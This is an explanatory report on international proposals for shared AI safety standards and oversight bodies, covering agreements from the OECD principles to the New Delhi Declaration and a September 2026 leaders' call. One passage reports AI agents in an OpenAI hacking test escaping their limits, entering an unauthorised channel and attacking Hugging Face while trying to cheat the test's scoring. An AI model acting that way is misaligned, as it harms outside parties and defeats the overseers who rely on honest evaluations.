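# International proposals for shared AI safety standards and oversight bodies

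## What would a shared safety standard or an international oversight body do?

Shared AI safety standards would hold the developers of the most powerful AI systems to the same basic rules in every country. Many proposals also call for an international body to write those rules, or to check that companies and governments follow them. Governments, AI companies and campaigners published many such plans in 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants agreement on common standards there before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI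 regulation* (2026).

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the summer of 2026, when the US government paused its release. The models that qualify change as AI improves, and governments do not always disclose their criteria. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models".

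A minimum safety standard is a requirement that every developer of frontier models would have to meet, whatever its country, though any country could still require more. For example, developers could be required to test each new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists other possible requirements, such as training methods that restrict dangerous abilities and monitoring after release.

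Security controls are measures that stop people from stealing a model or tampering with it. They mostly protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies the weights has the model. One example is a rule that no employee acting alone can copy the weights off the company's servers.

An oversight body is an international institution that sets AI standards, checks compliance or brings states together to discuss AI risks. This definition is wide enough to include the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026 and can do little more than host discussions among governments and others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, is a much stronger example from outside AI. It manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices and audits how well states apply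 its safety rules.

### Six jobs, from weakest to strongest

An international AI oversight body could assess the science, set standards, test models, collect incident reports, verify compliance, enforce the rules, or convene states in a crisis. Most proposals include a few of these functions.

Assessing the science requires action only from scientists. The UN already has a body that does this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members presented their first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

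Setting standards means writing down what developers should do in words that everyone interprets the same way. A common interpretation is hard to achieve: the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that the organisations writing technical AI standards had no common language, and no agreed definition even of "safety". A standard is also not binding until a government adopts it or a treaty includes it.

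So far, companies and national agencies do most model testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for instance, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An international body could run its own tests or pool the results of national ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path to an international agency. National institutes would first test a single generation of models, then build structures for sharing data and testing together. Compliance monitoring would begin only after that.

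Collecting incident reports would show governments what goes wrong across companies and countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests letting people report worrying incidents anonymously to a central body, and estimates that this could be working in under a year. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a nuclear precedent, a convention that requires states to give urgent notice of an accident. The reports are only useful in bulk if everyone defines an incident the same way. Even within one country, California and New York have already had to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident.

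Verifying compliance is a bigger step, because the body checks what companies and governments are doing instead of taking their word for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech method in which states would let international inspectors interview people who work on AI, in neutral places and with guarantees of privacy and safety. Other methods include audits of data centres. A familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its nuclear inspectors.

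Enforcement means penalizing those who break a rule. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation (United Nations, 1948), for example, states promise to close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and a state in default loses its votes in ICAO. Few AI proposals go that far. A body with no power to punish could still convene states in a crisis, for example by getting ministers and developers onto one call within hours of a serious failure.

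The UN advisory body ranked possible functions in a similar order, by what it called institutional "hardness". Scientific consensus was at the soft end, reporting and peer review were near the hard end, and compliance and accountability were the hardest. The governments and experts it consulted said that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for creating institutions to do this for AI. The body therefore did not recommend a new agency, but said that the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, among other developments, might change this. That was in September 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now.

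### The forums and what each can produce

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations, which no state has to follow, but it can create new bodies. It set up the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, and it decides how long they last. The panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

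The Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a decision, so the Council could not impose an AI rule on China or the United States, the two leading AI powers, against its will. It can still debate AI, as it did the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that not all countries supported the new forum.

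The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Its leaders issue declarations that have no legal force, including nine at their June 2026 summit in Évian. But the group can also found institutions that outlast a summit. In 1989 it created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The Task Force relies on countries reviewing one another rather than on a treaty, and a bad review damages a country's reputation.

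The G20 includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries. It usually issues consensus statements, which have no legal force. All members must accept the text, so one determined member can keep a sentence out. Like the G7, the G20 has created a lasting institution, the Financial Stability Board, which has monitored threats to the world's financial system since 2009. Britain plans to bring the G20 its proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

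The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. They have no fixed membership. The host invites governments and circulates a declaration, and each government decides whether to sign it. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that 58 countries, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain declined and complained that it lacked "operational clarity".

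Membership of these efforts is lopsided. The UN advisory body looked at seven non-UN AI initiatives from 2019 to 2024 and found that only the G7 members had joined all of them. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

### Five grades of adoption

News reports often describe a plan, a declaration and a law in much the same words. Five grades keep them apart:

1. **Proposed.** A government, company or group has put the idea forward.
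2. **Endorsed by some states.** Several governments back it, as 58 did in Paris.
3. **Agreed by all members of a forum.** Every member of the G20, say, has accepted the text.
4. **Put into operation.** Companies or governments are actually doing it, whether or not a law makes them.
5. **Legally binding.** A treaty or a national law requires it of somebody.

Airliner tracking shows how untidily a rule can pass through these grades. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished on 8 March 2014. Within two months, Malaysia's transport ministry recommended that ICAO look into a standard for real-time tracking, according to AIN's *MH370 Preliminary Report Recommends Flight Tracking* (2014). The standard was then a proposal. In February 2015, states at a safety conference in Montreal recommended that airlines track their aircraft every 15 minutes, according to ICAO's *States recommend new flight tracking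 performance standard* (2015). The states had endorsed the idea, but it was not yet in force.

ICAO's governing Council adopted the standard that November. This process is the closest aviation comes to agreement by all members, but it does not require unanimity. Under the Chicago Convention, two-thirds of the Council must vote in favour, and the rule then takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot or will not comply must immediately notify ICAO of how its practice differs. AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015) reports a start date of 8 November 2018, which gave airlines a long time to prepare.

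Meanwhile, FlightGlobal reported in 2015 that some airlines were already sending position updates voluntarily, and by late 2018 most major airlines could meet the standard. Only national regulators can turn an ICAO standard into a mandate. Aviation Today (2018) found that China, Europe, Malaysia and Singapore had done so, but that the US regulator, the largest in the world, had published no guidance. As far as anyone could tell from published rules, meeting the standard was optional in the United States.

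The grades can also be reached out of order in AI. American developers voluntarily give the government access to some models before release, so a form of pre-release testing is in operation even though no international agreement calls for it.

A high grade also does not make a rule a good one. When aircraft report their position every 15 minutes, a jet cruising at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres between reports. Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB (2017), warned that this interval might still leave too large an area to search. In 2022 ICAO adopted a stricter rule that requires an aircraft in distress to report its position every minute, but it covers only newly built aircraft. The ATSB expects older planes without the equipment to keep flying for decades.

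Aviation's main weakness as a model for AI is how slowly its standards are adopted. ICAO typically takes about two years to go from a first proposal to adoption. The UN scientific panel reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years, so a standard that suited the models available when it was first drafted could be badly out of date by the time it was adopted. The UN advisory body notes two other differences. Civil aviation is easy to separate from military aviation, while civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are not, and ICAO can rely on a well-established network of national regulators.

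### Why states might want common rules, and why they might not

The simplest argument for common rules is that AI risks extend beyond the reach of any one country's laws. Someone in one country can use a model from a second country to attack computer networks in a third. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even inside the country that passes it, since people there can access foreign products and be affected by accidents abroad.

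A shared standard could also keep competition from reducing safety testing. Suppose two rival states would both rather have careful testing everywhere than nowhere. If only one requires it, that state's companies fall months behind the other's. Each state therefore has a reason not to require testing, and both may end up with less of it than either wanted. A common rule removes this disadvantage, provided each state believes the other is following it.

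Countries without frontier developers also want to secure a say at all. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. The UN panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

Sovereignty and cost are both arguments against shared standards and oversight. A government that accepts an outside rule gives up some freedom to change course on a technology it may regard as central to its economy and army. Testing and security take money and time, and companies in two countries would bear most of the cost. Poorer states may have more urgent needs. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, while most other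 groups ranked safety first.

Distrust may be the hardest objection to answer, because the competition argument is weakest where it relies on trust between rivals. A common rule helps only if rivals can see that others obey it, and rivals are the least willing to let inspectors near their laboratories. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they think the great powers could share an interest in safe systems. At a closed-door discussion in July 2026, summarised by Brookings in August, experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. They suggested, among other topics, responding to incidents involving open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

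## What had governments already agreed on by early 2026?

Between May 2019 and February 2026, governments reached seven main international agreements on AI. Six are voluntary. The seventh, a Council of Europe treaty, will bind the countries that ratify it, but too few have done so for it to take effect. None of the seven gives an international body the power to inspect a frontier developer.

### The OECD and G20 principles (2019)

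The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019. All 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who develops or runs AI and five recommendations for governments. Under the safety principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and should not pose unreasonable risks, even when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the organisation expects countries to do their best to follow them. In June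 2019, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. They included the leaders of China, India and Russia, which had not adopted the OECD text.

These principles apply to all AI, from spam filters to frontier models, so they are too general for a developer to learn from them how much testing is enough or which risks are unreasonable. The OECD has revised them twice. In November 2023 it changed its definition of an AI system to make clear that generative AI is included. In May 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The committee in charge must report on them again within five years of the 2024 revision and at least once every ten years after that, which is a long time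 in AI given that ChatGPT is only four years old.

The OECD also built an online observatory that tracks national AI policies. In July 2024, the OECD partnered with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments. The Global Partnership has had 46 member countries since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

### The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023)

The G7 went further and wrote guidance specifically for developers of the most advanced AI, through a process named after Hiroshima, where Japan hosted the group's 2023 summit. In a statement of 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct.

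The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), reproduced in full in the policy database AGORA, lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems before release, partly with independent external testers, for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons, finding ways into computer networks and making copies of themselves. They should publish a report on every significant new release and share information about incidents with other developers and with governments. They should also restrict access to model weights and guard against theft by their own staff. Pre-release testing, incident reporting and security controls are all central to the proposals of 2026, so the G7 had already agreed on most of the main elements three years earlier.

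In its code of conduct, the G7 told developers not to build or release AI systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but it did not define "substantial" or specify how much risk is too much. It presented the code as a stopgap for companies to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules.

The G7 later added a framework for companies to report voluntarily on how they apply the code. The G7 planned to start using the framework in February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan has also gathered a Friends Group of governments that support the process. The group had 66 members and 38 partner organisations by March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Joining commits a government to little, since members only "support the spirit" of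 the process.

### The Bletchley Declaration (2023)

Two days after the G7 statement, Britain opened the first of the AI summits, at Bletchley Park. Britain wanted to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration there. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

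In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "issues of control".

The 2023 Bletchley Declaration set its signatories two tasks, which were to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to write their own national policies on them. It accepted that these policies might "differ based on national circumstances", so it did not set a common standard. It also said that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

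The scientific task led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, and leaves policy to governments. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, led the work. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit.

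A smaller group met on the second day of the summit to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the same summit text as the United States but was not in this group, so the governments that planned to work together on testing were the United States and its partners.

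### Seoul and the companies' commitments (2024)

The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The signatories described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", whereas Bletchley had concentrated on safety. They also backed the Hiroshima code and attached a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. All the texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

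A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement. China took part in the discussions but is not on the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Like China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul.

The ministers' statement was the closest any of the summits came to a minimum safety standard. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be "severe" unless somebody reduced them. They gave two examples of abilities that could qualify:

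- The model could meaningfully help people outside governments to develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

These are capability thresholds, meaning a rule would apply once tests showed that a model had a given capability. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit nine months later, but the statement that governments signed there contains no thresholds.

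Companies made more specific promises than governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

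Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to work roughly as follows:

1. The company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and gives examples.
2. It assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, to see how close they are to a threshold.
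3. It explains how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for example with stronger protection for unreleased weights.
4. If nothing it can do keeps the risk low enough, it does not develop or release the model at all.

The last step is much stronger than anything in the Hiroshima code, because it commits a company to stopping. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". A cautious company and a reckless one could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of risk. The companies also agreed to give governments some details that they could not publish, but no outside body had the job of checking. (A later section covers how well they kept these promises.)

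### The network of AI safety institutes (2024)

In the statement of intent from Seoul, leaders also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. By then, several governments had set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain founded one of the first in November 2023.

The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with institutes and government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members are the signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration plus Kenya, except that Germany and Italy take part only through the European Union. China has never been a member. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation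 on AI safety".

The British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade news service MLex reported the network's new name in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

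The UK government's official explanation, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described the network's purpose as shared ways of "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI" and called public trust vital to AI adoption. It used the word "safety" only in the network's old name. Britain became the network's coordinator.

The work has changed less than the name. Measuring what models can do was always a large part of safety institutes' work, and the ten members are the same. They met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for external evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, get a model to show its full abilities, and record results so that different testers can compare them.

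Guidance like this could make a common standard much easier to apply, because countries cannot share a threshold if their tests produce different results for the same model. But the guidance covers how to measure a model's abilities, and someone else would have to decide which results should stop a release.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024)

On 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, the Council of Europe adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its decommissioning.

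Ten parties signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, including Britain, the European Union, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). China has not signed.

Signing the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows support, but a signatory is bound only after it ratifies. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 and was still the only party to have done so in late October, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

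The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member states. The treaty would then take effect more than three months after the fifth ratification. If that came on 10 December 2026, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

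Even then, the treaty might have little effect on frontier models, because private companies make nearly all of them. Each country can either apply the treaty's main obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations directly, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act, which already binds companies that sell AI there. The United States and China would have no obligations unless they ratified the treaty.

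### The Paris statement (2025)

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The version of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 countries as signatories, this time including China.

The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international coordination. They launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study how AI affects work. They also reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel.

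The signatories gave safety one short paragraph. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and used "note", a weak verb in diplomacy, for the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models.

The United States and Britain did not sign. Reuters reported that the American government gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest". Their complaint about a lack of "operational clarity" is hard to interpret, because a government could make it whether it wanted stronger safety rules or none.

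### The New Delhi Declaration (2026)

India's AI Impact Summit, held in February 2026, was the fourth in the series and the first in the global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its declaration has more signatories than any earlier summit text. Published totals vary because some countries joined late. The list on an Indian embassy's website has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency that funds farming (Indian government, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Adding Costa Rica and Guatemala, which are not on that list, brings the total to 91, the figure India's technology ministry gave (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

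The United States, Britain and China all signed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text acceptable to all of these governments was unlikely to require much of any of them.

The declaration has seven themes, which India called "chakras": skills, access for poorer people, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing of AI resources and economic growth. Under these themes, the signatories acknowledged several new initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone can use. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text but never in the Bletchley Declaration, which was also non-binding.

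The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". In the passage closest to a safety section, "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not mention pre-release testing by governments, incident reporting or thresholds. AI companies separately made voluntary pledges at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

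### How the wording changed

The shift between 2023 and 2026 is clearest in how the governments at each summit described the dangers of AI.

| Summit | Official name | Wording on dangers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "severe risks" | Signed | Did not sign |
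| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "potential security aspects" | Signed | Signed |

One sentence that governments agreed on at Bletchley seems to reappear in a weaker form in the New Delhi text, even though AI had become far more capable in the meantime. At Bletchley, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important".

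Part of the explanation is probably that the summits grew. Most of the countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developers, and many worry more about being left out of AI than about what the strongest models might do. The hosts also had different priorities, with Britain building its summit around safety and India focusing on access and development. In the United States, the administration that took office in January 2025 was much less interested in international safety agreements than its predecessor.

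The United States and China both signed the strongest of the four texts as well as the weakest, so the difficulty of getting them to agree does not fully explain the weaker wording either.

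## What have countries asked of the United Nations?

In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set AI safety standards and help verify compliance. This went well beyond what the UN already had: a scientific panel, a yearly discussion forum and occasional Security Council debates.

### What the UN already had

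The panel and the forum began as proposals in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed the body's 39 experts in October 2023. According to CSIS, they wanted a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. They also proposed an exchange for AI standards, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat, but they did not recommend creating an AI agency.

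The report came out in September 2024. Later that month, UN members accepted the panel and the dialogue in principle in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025.

Governments had disagreed about who should control the panel. Many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many governments in the global South stressed states' right to shape it. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call for nominations, and the Assembly appoints them.

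Governments also kept military AI out of both bodies, preferring to discuss it in separate security forums. That leaves a large gap in the bodies' coverage of frontier models, because a company and an army can use the same model.

The panel published its first report in July 2026. Its figures on the pace of AI progress and the ownership of computing power give governments a common factual basis for debate. But the Assembly asked for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel can describe how well a model helps with a cyberattack, but has no mandate to say what level of help is unacceptable.

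The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva the same month. Its agenda covers safe development, the shortage of AI capacity in developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. The Geneva session placed no new duties on frontier developers. Guterres had promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI", and the Dialogue's main benefit is probably that it lets the many countries outside the earlier initiatives take part.

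### The Security Council debate of 2025

Britain first brought AI to the Security Council in 2023, according to its then deputy prime minister (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025). The Council returned to the subject on 24 September 2025, in a meeting chaired by the South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, shows that speakers wanted many different things from the UN.

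Guterres wanted a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also asked for coherent rules on AI across countries, protection against AI-generated deception in conflicts, and more help for countries that lack computing power and trained people. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued for smaller models that more countries could afford to build, and for shared public computing resources.

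Yoshua Bengio, who was not yet co-chair of the UN panel, spoke most directly about agreements on frontier AI. He told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement has to be verifiable. Verification, he said, would require technical advances in software and hardware, as it had for nuclear weapons.

CSIS reported that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing states, wanted the new Dialogue to take meaningful steps to address gaps in AI infrastructure and skills. China backed a global framework under the UN. Only the United States pushed back. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

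### Why Norway and Finland started a new initiative

A year later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, asked for a new institution. Støre had been phoning other leaders about AI since at least mid-September 2026, after a week in which Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre argued that governments would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

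An incident in July had made the worry much more concrete. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. AI agents in the test broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents joined a message space they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The agents were trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) lists the case among the events that sped up the debate on oversight.

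The leaders alluded to such events in their joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Finland's president published the call on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's yearly gathering of leaders in New York, and the Dutch government published it a day later.

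### What the leaders asked for

The call is under a page long and contains three requests, each to a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
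3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked for "mandatory" testing, but their request is less strict than it sounds because they addressed it to companies, which can bind themselves but cannot make law. The leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests, though several of them head governments that could propose such laws.

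Much also depends on what counts as "sufficient access" for evaluators. An evaluator who tests whether the public version of a model could help someone make a biological weapon mostly learns how reliably the model refuses. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much the model could actually help, which is what matters if someone later steals the weights or removes the safeguards. The leaders did not say whether companies should have to provide this version, and companies may be reluctant to do so.

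The leaders also did not say what should happen when a model does badly. Their call includes nothing like the promise to stop that companies made in Seoul, so a company could test a model, find a serious danger, publish the result, release the model anyway and still comply with the call.

The Hugging Face attack is a poor example to cite for pre-release testing, because it happened during a test and requiring more tests would not have prevented it. Rules on how to run dangerous tests, such as keeping the agents off the open internet, would have been more relevant, but the call includes no such rules.

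Incident reporting fits the case better. By its own account, OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, linked them to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. That was quick, but other governments had to rely on the company to disclose the incident voluntarily. With shared reporting, the government that first received a report would pass it on to others. Governments would have to agree on what makes an incident "serious", including whether the term covers agents that break into another company's computers if nobody is hurt and the developer stops them within days.

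The second request would also benefit countries without AI laboratories. Only nine countries and the European Union belong to the international network of AI institutes, and most other governments have to rely on what developers or other governments tell them about a model's capabilities. Access to trusted evaluation would let them check those claims.

The third request is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. Asking to "explore creating" an institution commits nobody to create one. The leaders did not specify that the institution should be part of the UN, and they did not mention enforcement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, a news report by Stanciuc (2026), described a body that would "verify compliance", but the leaders used the vaguer phrase "enable verification". An institution could enable verification by developing measuring tools and training inspectors,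 while states did the checking themselves.

Some of the requested functions would also be much harder to set up than others. The General Assembly could pass an ordinary resolution to create a body that convenes states, as it did for the Dialogue. Verification would probably require a treaty first, which usually takes years to negotiate, and the leaders set no timetable.

### Who signed and who stayed away

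The call launched with 22 signatories: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The 11 European countries are Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

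The number of signatory countries rose to 21 on 22 September. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. France joined on 23 September, the day it convened the Security Council to discuss AI. Two days later, Perspektif counted 26 countries on Norway's updated list. The United States, China and Britain were still missing. Italy and Poland were also missing, and von der Leyen's signature does not commit them.

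The United States and China matter most because, according to the UN panel, they together have about 90% of the computing power of the world's largest AI supercomputers. The signatories together therefore have at most about 10%. They can regulate what companies sell in their own markets but have little direct power over how American and Chinese companies train and test their models.

Britain's absence is harder to explain. Its AI Security Institute already does the sort of testing the leaders wanted, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global AI agreement that same week. Burnham intended to broker the agreement through Britain's G20 presidency, so the government may have preferred to promote its own plan, but this is a guess.

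### What the Security Council heard in 2026

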